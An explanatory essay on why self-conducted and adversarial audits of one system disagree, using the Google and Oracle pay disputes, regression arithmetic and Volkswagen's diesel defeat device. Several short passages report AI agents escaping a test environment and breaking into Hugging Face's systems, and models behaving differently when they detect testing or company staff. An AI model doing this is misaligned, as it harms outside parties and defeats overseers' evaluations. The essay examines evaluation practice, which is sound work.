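# When self-conducted audits and adversarial audits of the same system disagree

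## What the two kinds of audit are and where their results can part

An audit compares a system's behaviour with an expectation, which may come from a law, a contract, a published standard or the promises of the organisation that runs the system. Companies, regulators, researchers and journalists audit pay systems, cars, hiring software and AI models. Sometimes two auditors examine the same system and report opposite results.

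In April 2017, Google's head of personnel wrote that a review of 52 job categories had found no gender pay gap (Naughton, *Our focus on pay equity*, 2017). Four days earlier, a US Department of Labor official had told a court that her agency had found "systemic compensation disparities" against women across nearly the whole company (DW, *Google accused of 'systemic' gender pay gaps*, 2017). Both sides used Google's pay data, but from different years.

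Two honest and competent audits of the same system can disagree, usually because of choices that don't appear in either headline. Sometimes, though, the cause is that somebody was lying or incompetent.

### Who asks, who holds the data, who pays and who publishes

Papers use the usual terms for auditors inconsistently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses "external" for an independent firm that the organisation hires. *AI auditing* (2024) calls the same firm "internal" because it has a contract with the organisation under examination. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) add that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits, and they suggest examining the actual arrangements rather than relying on labels. An audit's place on the scale from self-audit to adversarial audit depends mainly on four arrangements: who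 chooses the question, who holds the data, who pays, and who may publish.

A self-audit is an examination of a system by the organisation that makes or runs it, or by someone it hires and directs. The organisation picks the question, holds all the data, pays for the work and decides whether anyone else sees the result. Its great advantage is that nobody outside has the same records or the same staff to explain them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that insiders may share blind spots, and that a company that wants to ship a product may press its safety team to narrow the scope or sign off early. The organisation's control over publication is another weakness. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models.

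In a cooperative outside audit, an independent body examines the system on terms negotiated with the organisation, including the question to be studied. The organisation shares some of its data, and the terms for payment and publication vary by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one set of terms. Testers sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result. The company reviews and approves what they publish. Its sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models, and the testers' own findings from those models, as OpenAI's confidential information.

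Negotiation can narrow an inquiry considerably. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation by three outside researchers after OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had seven questions, all agreed beforehand. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking AI companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control and to make no payment contingent on findings. OpenAI's 2025 terms meet the condition on payment but not the one on editorial control, because OpenAI approves each publication.

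In an adversarial audit, an outsider looks for faults in a system and does not need the organisation's approval to publish. Such auditors choose their own targets, raise their own funding and usually struggle to get data. Regulators get more data because the law can oblige a company to hand over records, but even they may not get everything they ask for. Naughton (2017), in *Update on the Department of Labor Lawsuit*, reported that a judge found the Labor Department's demands on Google "over-broad" in July 2017. Working independently also means that the organisation does not correct the auditor's mistakes. *AI auditing* describes outside auditors as "taking on whatever methods suit their objectives", and readers have as much reason to check those methods as the company's.

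The same evaluator can work at several points on this scale. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, marks most of the listed reports "Partnership" and those on the Chinese DeepSeek models "No company involvement". It takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free use of models from companies. An evaluator's position can also change while the model stays the same. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), testers may publish freely about a model already on the market, but need prior approval to publish what they found before its release.

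### An audit as a chain of choices

Between the system and the verdict, every auditor makes a series of decisions. Two audits can part at any of them:

- The version of the system. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, while the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).
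- The sample of cases. A medical AI tool may do well on old records that its maker selected and badly on the next hospital's patients.
- The test conditions. Some AI models answer a little more cautiously when they take the user for an employee of an AI company, reports Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so staff and strangers may see different behaviour.
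- The measure. Until 2019 the US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition, and so for years it missed large gaps in error rates between groups, Raji and colleagues write.
- The comparison or adjustment. Google may have compared women with men in the same job, and the Labor Department with men in similar jobs, on a reading quoted in CBS News' *Google Says It Has No Gender Pay Gap*.
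- The threshold. A face-matching program that reports a match at a similarity score of 80 makes more false matches than the same program set at 95.
- The rule for reaching a verdict. One auditor clears a firm unless some job category shows a statistically significant gap; another pools the categories and finds against it.

NIST did not make the products it was testing, so its omission shows that even an outside auditor can overlook a fault for years by not measuring it.

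With AI models, the effort that testers put in also affects the result. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* recommends that evaluations disclose, among other things, the tools the model could use, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities and the resources they had. Access matters at every stage, since an outsider may be unable to get the early version or different sample they want to test. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit can mislead within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems.

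### Three kinds of disagreement

Sometimes the two audits measure different things. A commentator proposed the same-job reading of the Google dispute within days of the event, and if it is right, both statements could be true. More data would not settle such a dispute, because the disagreement is about which comparison the law or fairness requires.

Sometimes the two audits answer the same question with different methods. Suppose two auditors both measure the difference between a program's average predictions for two groups. If one can test the program on 4 cases and the other on 100, they will probably get different figures even if neither makes a mistake. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of this type on 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and found that the auditor's data and computing power affected the audits' accuracy more than access to the program's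 inner workings did. The difference being measured has a true value, and one estimate is closer to it. Auditors can find out why their estimates differ through reconciliation, which means changing one audit's choices to match the other's, one at a time, to see which choice changes the result.

Sometimes one of the audits is mistaken or dishonest. A programmer may mislabel a column, or a company may withhold a bad result. Goyal and colleagues also simulated a developer who passes off a program's response to one input as its response to another. Error and fraud call for different remedies, and outside auditors can commit either. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that outside evaluators with little time and information can miss a model's dangerous ability or overstate it.

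The boundaries are not clear. If a company tries ten defensible methods and publishes the most flattering result, that result misleads even though no single step was an error. *Access Denied* (2025) argues that disputes over auditors' methods come in large part from poor access, which is plausible wherever an outsider had to guess at something the company knew. But poor access can't explain every dispute, because two auditors with every payslip could still disagree about whether two engineers do similar work.

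### The statistics behind a verdict

Pay data show most of the statistics that these disputes involve. Suppose that women at a firm earn $10,000 less than men on average. Part of the difference may come from the jobs they hold. Regression is a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once, and a simple version here would be:

pay = a + b × (woman) + c × (job level) + d × (years of experience) + error

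"Woman" equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Job level and experience are control variables, which the analyst holds constant. The number b is the adjusted gap, the average difference between women and men at the same level with the same experience. If most of the $10,000 comes from women holding lower-level jobs, b will be close to zero. Whether that clears the firm depends on how people got their job levels, which this regression cannot show.

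The standard error measures the uncertainty in any such estimate. It is roughly how much the estimate would typically vary if chance had produced a different set of employees. If a job category has 20 men and 20 women, and individual salaries typically lie about $15,000 from the average, the standard error of the gap is 15,000 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about $4,700. Suppose the women in this category earn $5,000 less on average than the men.

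Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant if, with no true difference, chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which in practice means the gap is at least about two standard errors from zero. This one is only about one standard error away, so the auditor reports "no significant difference". But a true gap of $10,000 is as close to the estimate as a gap of zero, and "no significant difference" means only that the data are too thin to tell the two apart. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the standard error would drop to about $470, and the same $5,000 gap would be overwhelming evidence of a true difference.

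The rule for reaching a verdict can decide the outcome. Imagine a firm with 50 of these small categories and a true shortfall of $5,000 in every one. If each category were tested separately, about four in five would show no significant gap. Pooled, they give a standard error of about $670, which puts the gap more than seven standard errors from zero. Naughton explained that Google based its verdict on finding no statistically significant differences within job categories at the usual 95% level. Google had some 70,000 employees, so its categories were probably far larger than those in the example, and the arithmetic is no evidence that it missed anything. The example does show why an audit should report the size of its groups alongside its verdict.

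Auditors who hunt for faults run the opposite risk. If they do 52 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a firm that pays men and women identically, two or three will typically come out "significant" by luck (52 × 0.05 = 2.6), and the chance of at least one is about 93%. An outsider who publishes one such result and leaves out the other 51 tests has not shown that the firm has a pay gap.

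The same caution applies to tests that count failures. If an AI model gives no harmful answers in 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would give none in 100 attempts about one time in twenty.

### Evaluations of AI models

Two types of test matter most for the AI cases. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users, for instance by deceiving them. A model may be able to do great harm but show no inclination to, or the reverse, so passing one type of test is little evidence that it would pass the other.

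AI companies run most of these evaluations on their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, says that internal teams typically carry out the evaluations and outside assessors may complement them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) noted that OpenAI's safety framework promised outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities only where the company judged that a release warranted deeper testing. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that in July 2026 outside testing was still voluntary for companies.

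Some companies have since begun to let outside auditors in. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would work inside the company. One of them, the non-profit AI lab Transluce, is auditing OpenAI's self-audit with the company's cooperation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the lab is spending six weeks studying how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it was meant to achieve).

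## Which employees are compared: pay at Google and Oracle

An auditor looking for a gender pay gap has to decide which men to compare each woman with. Google's analysts, the US Labor Department and a group of former employees all studied Google's pay, and their findings ranged from no gap to a shortfall of $16,800 a year for women. The disputes over Google's pay ended without a judgment on the evidence, but a similar dispute at the software company Oracle did reach one, which went against the outside auditor.

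### The regression and its controls

Economists usually measure pay gaps in percentages, which they get by putting the logarithm of pay into the regression instead of pay itself. The simplest version, which Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, compare with several rivals, looks like this:

log(pay) = α + δ × (woman) + β₁ × (control 1) + β₂ × (control 2) + … + error

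Here δ is the adjusted gap, now as a proportion of pay, so a δ of −0.02 means a gap of about 2%. Economists also call δ the unexplained gap and say that the controls explain the rest. They mean only that pay and the controls move together, whether or not the employer had a good reason for the pattern.

A hypothetical firm has 100 men and 100 women, and pays every senior employee 200 and every junior employee 100. Sixty of the men and 40 of the women are senior. The average man earns 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 100 = 160 and the average woman earns 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140, so the gap is 20. Controlling for job level reduces the gap to zero, because employees at the same level earn the same.

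Both figures are correct. Which one matters depends on how the firm chose its senior employees. Suppose 60 of the women were as well qualified as the 60 men it made senior, but it promoted only 40 of them. The other 20 women lose 100 each, or 2,000 in total, which averages 20 across all 100 women and accounts for the entire gap. An auditor who controls for level would miss this discrimination. If only 40 women were qualified, zero is the better answer, and an auditor who reports the 20 as underpayment is wrongly accusing the firm.

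Performance ratings raise the same problem. If managers underrate women, an auditor who holds the rating constant is comparing women with men who did worse work. Lawyers and economists call a control "tainted" when the employer's discrimination may have shaped it. But leaving out every control that might be tainted groups together people with different duties, which makes ordinary differences in pay look like a gap between the sexes. The auditor can't settle the matter from pay figures alone, and also needs evidence about how the firm hires, promotes and rates people, and good measures of their qualifications.

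### What splitting the workforce does

Narrow job categories allow closer comparisons, but they can hide a gap that pooling the categories would reveal. Suppose women at a firm earn 2% less than men in every category, individual pay typically lies about 10% from the category's average, and each category has 15 men and 15 women. The standard error of the gap in one category is 10% × √(1/15 + 1/15), or about 3.7%. Dividing the 2% gap by this standard error gives a z-score of about 0.5. Only about one category in twelve would reach the usual significance threshold of 2.

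Averaging the gaps across 50 such categories shrinks the standard error by a factor of √50, to about 0.5%, and raises z to about 3.9. If there were no true gap, chance would produce a result that extreme about once in 10,000 tries.

This kind of pooling compares engineers with engineers and accountants with accountants, then averages the gaps. It works well when the gaps are mostly in the same direction. If women were 2% behind in 25 categories and 2% ahead in the other 25, the pooled gap would be zero and the auditor would miss both problems. The case against Oracle failed because its pooling came close to ignoring the categories altogether.

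### Google's account and the Labor Department's

Google's late 2016 self-audit, which covered 52 job categories, started before the company had finalized anyone's pay. As Naughton described the process, analysts who could not see employees' gender proposed a salary, bonus and stock award for each person, based on role, level, location and performance ratings. Managers could change the amount within limits if they gave a legitimate reason. Google then compared the adjusted amounts for men and women in the same job category. Setty (2019) writes in *Our annual pay equity review* that when the company finds a difference in proposed pay, it raises the pay of those who are behind.

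The exercise therefore corrects pay as well as auditing it, which is sensible for an employer. But a formula that sets pay by level and rating will give men and women of the same level and rating the same pay almost by construction, so the final check could mainly detect bias in the managers' adjustments. If Google had put women in the wrong level or rated them too low, the check would probably have missed it.

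The Labor Department could audit Google's pay because the company signed a $600,000 advertising contract with the federal government in 2014. Contractors had to accept audits by the department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which picked Google's headquarters at random in September 2015. According to Weissman, in *Administrative Law Judge Winnows OFCCP's Data Request*, Google handed over about 40 items of pay data on each of the 21,114 people who worked there on 1 September 2015. The department then asked for the same data for 2014, salary histories going back as far as 1998, and contact details for more than 25,000 employees. Google refused, and the department sued in January 2017. The department made its allegation of company-wide underpayment during this dispute over records.

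The department wanted the histories because it had a theory about the cause. It argued that women negotiate lower starting salaries than men and that later raises build on the starting salary. Courthouse News' *Google Must Turn Over Some Data in Gender-Bias Probe* reports Judge Steven Berlin's finding that Google raised an offer only for applicants with a higher competing offer or a higher current wage, and did not negotiate with new graduates. He wrote that the department had "offered nothing credible or reliable" to show that its theory was more than speculation. In July 2017 he allowed the department to have part of the 2014 data and contact details for up to 8,000 people.

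The ruling and the company's own finding of no gap hardly support each other, though Naughton presented them together as if they did. Berlin was deciding which records the department could obtain, and his criticism concerned the cause of a gap, not whether one existed. Weissman, who thought the ruling a significant victory for Google, notes that it had nothing to do with the merits of the audit. Berlin also recorded that the department "refused any explanation of its analysis", citing a legal privilege that protects officials' internal deliberations, so neither Google nor anyone else could check the accusation.

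Part of the department's result came out that September, when three former employees brought the lawsuit *Ellis v. Google*. JURIST's *Former Google employees gender discrimination lawsuit* (2017) quotes their complaint, which put the difference between men's and women's pay at "six to seven standard deviations" in nearly every job classification. This figure is a z-statistic, which measures how sure the analyst can be that some gap exists. With enough employees, even a tiny pay gap will produce a large z-statistic.

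The size of the pay gap the department found depends on how it grouped employees. eWeek's *Lawsuit Claims Google Systematically Compensates Women Less Than Men* describes a regression on all 21,000 headquarters staff. A 2018 report cited by The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) put women at 31% of Google's whole workforce. If the same share held at headquarters, and pay typically differed by about 10% from what the controls predicted, a gap of only about 1% across all 21,000 people would produce a z of 6.5. Within a single classification of 400 people, the same z would require a gap of about 7%. The published figure is consistent with both gaps, although they would be very different accusations.

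Analyses done without access to the payroll also disagreed. In a spreadsheet that employees built of their own salaries, women earned less at five of six job levels, according to BuzzFeed News' *Three Ex-Googlers Just Sued The Company For Allegedly Discriminating Against Women*. Wilson, of an employers' association, reports that the jobs website Glassdoor found no systematic gap in the salaries people had posted there after controlling for age, education, experience, job title and location. People who volunteer their salaries are not a random sample of the staff, so neither result should be given much weight against payroll data.

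### Underpaid men and two settlements

In March 2019 Google announced that it had been underpaying some men. Its latest pay review covered 91% of employees. Shoot (2019) reports in *At Google, a Rarity* that men in one group of software developers had received less than women from the discretionary funds that managers hand out. The group was a single large job code, Level 4 Software Engineer. To correct this and other differences across the company, Google paid $9.7 million to 10,677 employees, an average of about $900, according to 9to5Google. It did not disclose how many of them were men.

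The result is decent evidence that Google's check could catch uneven use of managers' discretion. It doesn't show whether Google had put people in the right levels. Suppose Google had kept some women at Level 4 who deserved Level 5. The women at Level 4 would then be stronger engineers, on average, than the men at that level, and managers might well reward them with extra pay. The review would find that men were underpaid, even though Google had wronged the women. No published data show whether anything like this happened. MPR News' *Google pay study finds it underpaid men for some jobs* (2019) quotes the announcement, in which Lauren Barbato, Google's lead analyst for pay equity, conceded that comparing people in the same job, at the same level, location and performance, was "only part of the story", because levels, ratings and promotions also affect pay.

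The Labor Department settled with Google in February 2021 for amounts that were small for a company of that size. *Google LLC, US Department of Labor settlement resolves alleged pay, hiring discrimination* lists $1,353,052 in back pay and interest for 2,565 women in engineering jobs, an average of about $530 each. Another $1,232,000 went to 1,757 female and 1,219 Asian applicants whom Google had not hired as software engineers, and Google set aside at least $1.25 million for pay adjustments over the next five years. The pay allegations now concerned software engineers in Mountain View, Seattle and Kirkland, whereas the department's 2017 accusation had covered nearly the entire workforce. The announcement doesn't explain what became of the rest of that accusation, and it doesn't give the controls or the size of the pay gap.

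The former employees' lawsuit was about much more money. Their expert, the economist David Neumark, estimated that Google paid women about $16,800 a year less than "the similarly-situated man", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Women suing Google over gender bias win class-action status* (2021). Google replied that people with the same job code work on very different products and do not necessarily do similar work. The test under California law is whether work is "substantially similar", and in May 2021 the judge held that jobs need not be identical to meet it. He let the case go forward on behalf of all women in the covered jobs. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *2026 Developments In Equal Pay Litigation Book* (2026), each side had an expert analysis of Google's pay data, and the two contradicted each other. The judge did not have to choose between them at that stage, and the case never went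 to trial.

Google agreed in June 2022 to pay $118 million to about 15,500 women in 236 job titles, and the court gave final approval that October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ellis v. Google*. That is about $7,600 per woman before lawyers' fees. Google also accepted outside scrutiny of the two things in dispute. Lieff Cabraser, one of the women's law firms, announced in *Plaintiffs and Google Agree to $118 Million Settlement* (2022) that an independent expert would examine how Google assigns levels to new hires and a labor economist would review its pay equity studies, with an outside monitor supervising for three years. Google told reporters that it still strongly believed in the equity of its policies, according to Gordon's *Google is paying $118 million to settle a lawsuit* (2022).

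### Where the Google audits differed

| | Google, late 2016 | Labor Department, 2017 | *Ellis* plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose pay | Employees in 52 major job categories | About 21,000 people at headquarters in September 2015 | Women in covered jobs in California since September 2013 |
| Compared with | Men in the same job category | Not disclosed | Men in the same job code and location |
| Other factors used | Level, location, performance ratings | Not disclosed | Not clear from press reports |
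| Published result | No statistically significant gap | z of 6 to 7, according to the *Ellis* complaint | $16,800 a year |

The department may have compared Google employees in similar jobs rather than the same job. That description fits *Ellis* less well, because the women also referred in their court filing to men "in the same job code and location", and a Google job code could include the level, as in Level 4 Software Engineer. If the $16,800 comes from that comparison, unfair level assignments can't explain it.

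Other differences might explain the disagreement. Google used performance ratings, and Neumark may not have. Google tested the pay it was proposing for the coming year and could fix any gap it found, while the lawsuit concerned what women had received since 2013. It is also possible that one of the analyses was wrong. The two experts could have narrowed this down in an afternoon by adding performance ratings to Neumark's regression and checking how much of the $16,800 gap remained. If they did this, the result never became public. Google also did not publish the number of people in each of its 52 categories, the gaps it had measured there, or what the gaps were when it left out level and rating.

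The settlements don't fill these gaps. A company that thinks it has a one-in-eight chance of losing $1 billion at trial does about as well by paying $118 million, even if it is convinced that its pay is fair. Plaintiffs with an excellent case may also accept less than they are owed to avoid years of appeals. Even small cases can be costly. Weissman reports that by the summer of 2017 Google had spent nearly $500,000 answering the department's requests in a case involving a $600,000 contract.

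### Oracle goes to trial

The Labor Department audited Oracle's headquarters in 2014 and sued in January 2017. It claimed that the company owed women and minorities $400 million in wages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Defeats Labor Department’s $400 Million Pay Bias Claims* (2020). The department could not blame a lack of data this time, because Oracle turned over more than 85 million fields of it, according to the American Society of Employers' *OFCCP Experiences Major Loss in Oracle Audit Case*. The department again tried to keep its reasoning private, but Hogan Lovells reported at the time that the judge ordered it to give Oracle the facts behind its claims. Oracle could therefore challenge the department's method in open court, which Google never got the chance to do.

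For its original complaint, the department ran a separate regression for each job function, a broad grouping such as product development or technical support. Mondaq's *OFCCP Takes Aim at Oracle's Hiring and Compensation Practices* lists the controls, which included job title, career level, specialty, time at the company and an estimate of earlier experience. At the trial in December 2019, the department relied on an outside expert, Janice Madden, but Judge Richard Clark did not accept her work. JD Supra's *OFCCP Loses Oracle Case At Trial* (2020), a commentary openly hostile to the department, quotes his decision of September 2020. Clark called the analysis "highly aggregated" and wrote that it did not compare employees who did similar work. He found that its measures of education and experience were "very rough estimates" that poorly captured what Oracle paid for.

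There is a reasonable argument for comparing broad groups. If Oracle steered women into worse-paid jobs, then job title itself reflects discrimination, and an auditor who controls for it will hide the steering, just as controlling for level hid it in the firm with 60 senior men and 40 senior women. The department made this argument as a separate claim, but Clark rejected it because Madden's model did not cover how people came to hold their jobs and left out the main factor in that. The department had therefore assumed, without showing, that job assignments were discriminatory. In its self-audit, Google assumes the opposite, that levels and ratings are fair, and it hasn't published evidence for that either.

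Oracle's preferred comparison has its own weakness. In a private lawsuit, *Jewett v. Oracle*, the company argued that duties vary so much within a job code that even comparisons at that level are improper. If an auditor kept dividing employees by their duties, the categories would become too small to reveal a gap of 2%, or even 5%, well before each one contained a single employee.

Clark called his "a case about discrimination, not simply a disparity", as quoted in the HR Policy Association's *DOL Judge Rules No Systemic Bias* (2020). The department had to prove that Oracle discriminated, and its failure to do so does not prove that Oracle paid women fairly. The women in *Jewett*, who worked in the same three job functions, alleged a pay gap of $13,000 a year within job codes, a much closer comparison than those Clark had objected to. Hemenway, in *California Superior Court Grants Class Certification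 in Equal Pay Case*, reports that in April 2020 the judge in *Jewett* let more than 4,100 women sue together and left a jury to decide which side's statistician was more persuasive.

The department chose not to appeal Clark's decision. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020) attributes much of the ruling to the judge's view of the witnesses and to a lack of evidence beyond the statistics. Federal audits of this kind have since ended. President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025, and the department withdrew the regulations effective 26 October 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*. European Union law, by contrast, requires some employers to assess their pay jointly with workers' representatives.

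### One dataset, 180 estimates

The two sides' analyses at Google and Oracle differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each choice mattered. Strittmatter and Wunsch isolated the effect of the statistical method by changing only that and keeping the same list of worker and job characteristics. They used a 2016 survey of 1.7 million employees in Switzerland, almost a third of the country's workforce, in which employers report pay from their own records. They combined five rules about whom to compare, six estimation methods, three ways of entering the controls and two sectors, which produced 180 estimates. They ran all the analyses themselves, unlike studies that give one dataset to many analysts.

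Strittmatter and Wunsch's benchmark was the Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, the method most studies use. The analyst fits a pay equation to the men alone, uses it to predict what each woman would earn if employers paid her like a man with her characteristics, and averages the difference between predicted and actual pay. But when Strittmatter and Wunsch looked for men who matched on every characteristic in the data, they found none for 89% of women in the private sector and 70% in the public sector. For these women, the equation extrapolates from men with different jobs, industries or working hours.

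The alternative is matching, which compares each woman only with men who share her most important characteristics and drops women who have no match. With the version Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend, the unexplained gap was 23% smaller than the benchmark in the private sector and 50% smaller in the public sector. The simple regression at the start of this section gave gaps up to 29% larger than the benchmark.

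The smaller figures are not necessarily the true ones. Matching makes the comparison fairer for the women who remain, but it leaves out women with no comparable man, and no data can show what such a man would earn. An employer who wanted to report a small pay gap could insist on strict matching and quietly drop the jobs that only women do. Strittmatter and Wunsch also had no record of actual work experience, and they warn that their unexplained gap does not necessarily measure discrimination.

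One company has a far narrower mix of jobs than a whole economy, so the choice of method may matter less inside Google or Oracle. Still, the Swiss results give a rough idea of how much honest analysts might disagree when using the same data and controls. Changing the method alone cut the gap by as much as half but never eliminated it, so method probably can't explain the whole difference between "no gap" and $16,800. But it could easily reverse a verdict that depends on statistical significance. In the firm with 50 job categories, the pooled gap of 2% had a z of 3.9. If the gap were halved and the standard error stayed the same, z would fall to about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for significance, and the auditor would report no significant difference.

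## The conditions of the test: diesel cars in the laboratory and on the road

The two sides in the pay disputes grouped and adjusted the records differently. Tests of diesel cars have disagreed just as sharply even when the car, pollutant and limit were the same. In 2013 a university team tested two Volkswagens that passed comfortably in a laboratory and found that on ordinary roads they emitted 5 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and harm the lungs.

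### How a car passes

Before a carmaker can sell a new model, it has to show that the model stays within pollution limits. A technician drives the car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under the wheels while the car stays in place. The rollers resist the wheels about as much as air drag and tyre friction would on a flat road. The technician follows a driving cycle, which prescribes a speed for every second of the test, while instruments collect and analyse the exhaust. The result is in grams of pollutant per kilometre.

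In the United States, carmakers run most of these tests themselves, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats some. In Europe, carmakers have usually paid a testing firm to run or witness the tests, often at the carmaker's own site, and a national authority then approves the model. Certification is therefore close to a self-audit, except that the regulator chooses the test method and the emissions limit.

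A fixed cycle makes results comparable. If every car makes the same trip at about the same temperature, a difference between two results probably comes from the cars. The drawback is that the maker knows the whole trip in advance.

Outsiders can test a car outside the fixed cycle with a portable emissions measurement system. WVU Today, West Virginia University's news service, describes it as laboratory equipment shrunk to the size of a couple of shoe boxes. It analyses exhaust from the tailpipe while somebody drives the car in traffic, and records data from the engine's computer. On the road, drivers accelerate harder than the cycle requires, climb hills, carry luggage and start the engine on freezing mornings. An engine under heavy load burns hotter and forms more nitrogen oxides, and the equipment that cleans the exhaust works badly when it is cold. Two drives in the same car can therefore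 give quite different figures without any cheating, and nobody can repeat either drive exactly.

### Three diesels in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, paid West Virginia University for the study that exposed Volkswagen. Other researchers had already measured high emissions from diesels on European roads. The ICCT hoped that cars built for America's stricter limits would show European legislators that clean diesels were feasible, and it was not looking for cheating. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (2016), by Carder, Besch and colleagues on the university team, gives this history and puts the award at about $69,000.

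The team planned to drive around West Virginia and northern Florida but moved the project to southern California to find suitable cars. It added tests at the state air regulator's laboratory there as a baseline. Between March and May 2013, the team drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW on five routes: highways in Los Angeles, the nearby foothills, and the downtowns of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco.

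On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US standard for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly met the standard, except on the hilly route. In California's laboratory, the Jetta emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the Passat 0.016, both below the limit of 0.044. The Jetta therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, and the Passat roughly 14 to 55 times.

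The laboratory results make the study convincing because both Volkswagens passed, in a regulator's laboratory rather than the maker's. Without those results, Volkswagen could have replied that the team had happened to pick two faulty cars. The team also ran its portable instrument alongside the laboratory's analysers on the Passat, so a bad instrument is an unlikely explanation for readings this high. Only the test conditions changed, while the cars, the pollutant and the limit stayed the same, so this is an almost pure case of reconciliation. The team had no laboratory figures for the BMW, but the car's mostly clean drives showed that a diesel could meet the standard in Californian traffic.

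### Why a car emits more on the road

Test conditions can also create a gap between laboratory and road results without anybody cheating, because the driving cycle may be too gentle. Fuel use shows this best, since a car's carbon dioxide emissions are proportional to the fuel it burns. Europe began replacing its old cycle with a more realistic one in 2017, and for a while dealers sold cars certified under each. ICCT (2024) compared the two groups using drivers' fuel records. Among cars from 2018, real emissions exceeded the official figure by 32.7% for those certified under the old cycle and by 7.7% for those certified under the new one.

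Some of that difference probably arose because makers had spent decades learning the old cycle and had barely started on the new one. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, report that the gap under the old cycle grew from 4% for cars sold in 2001 to about 37% for those sold in 2016. Driving habits can't have changed enough to explain a ninefold increase. More likely, makers tuned their cars to the test, for instance by choosing engine settings that suit the speeds in the cycle, which can be legal. The gap began to widen again under the new cycle, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022.

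Volkswagen instead used software that sensed when the car was undergoing an official test, according to the EPA's notice of violation of 18 September 2015. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and made them less effective at other times. Regulators call such software a defeat device. It can produce a far bigger gap between laboratory and road emissions of nitrogen oxides than tuning usually produces in fuel use. If a car's exhaust treatment removes 95% of the nitrogen oxides in the laboratory and 50% on the road, the car emits ten times as much on the road.

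An auditor can change the test slightly to check whether a car recognises it. *Road tested* (Baldino, Tietge and colleagues, 2017) describes how the British, Dutch and German governments ran variations on the official cycle after the scandal, some with all the speeds raised by 10%. Such changes should somewhat raise the emissions of a car that its maker has merely tuned to the cycle, but a car that no longer recognises the test may emit several times as much. Carder and colleagues suggested that regulators use "surprise" cycles or change the cycles periodically. People who test AI models have a similar problem, since some models can detect that they are being tested.

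In the Californian study, the downtown Los Angeles route included part of the 1970s route from which engineers had derived the American city test cycle. The Jetta's emissions were at least 15 times the limit even there. This is hard to explain by an unrepresentative cycle, though traffic had surely changed in 40 years.

The university team had a clue but no proof, and it had no access to the software. It published its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and announced a voluntary recall that December, but the regulators kept testing and found that the recall had done little. According to the EPA's notice, the company explained itself only when the regulators made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels. Its engineers admitted to the defeat device on 3 September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report. Baldino and colleagues put the number of affected cars at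 590,000 in the United States and 11 million worldwide.

### Fiat Chrysler's objection

The same university laboratory later tested five diesel Jeep Grand Cherokees and Ram 1500 pickups made by Fiat Chrysler. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reports that the 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the standard in urban and rural driving, and that the Rams reached about 25 times the standard on the highway.

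Fiat Chrysler objected that a plaintiffs' law firm appeared to have commissioned the tests for use in court, and that comparing road results with a laboratory limit was unfair. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that who pays can affect what auditors report. Lawyers suing a carmaker also have little reason to publish a clean result. But payment alone can't make a truck emit 25 times the limit, and anyone with a portable instrument and the same model could check the result.

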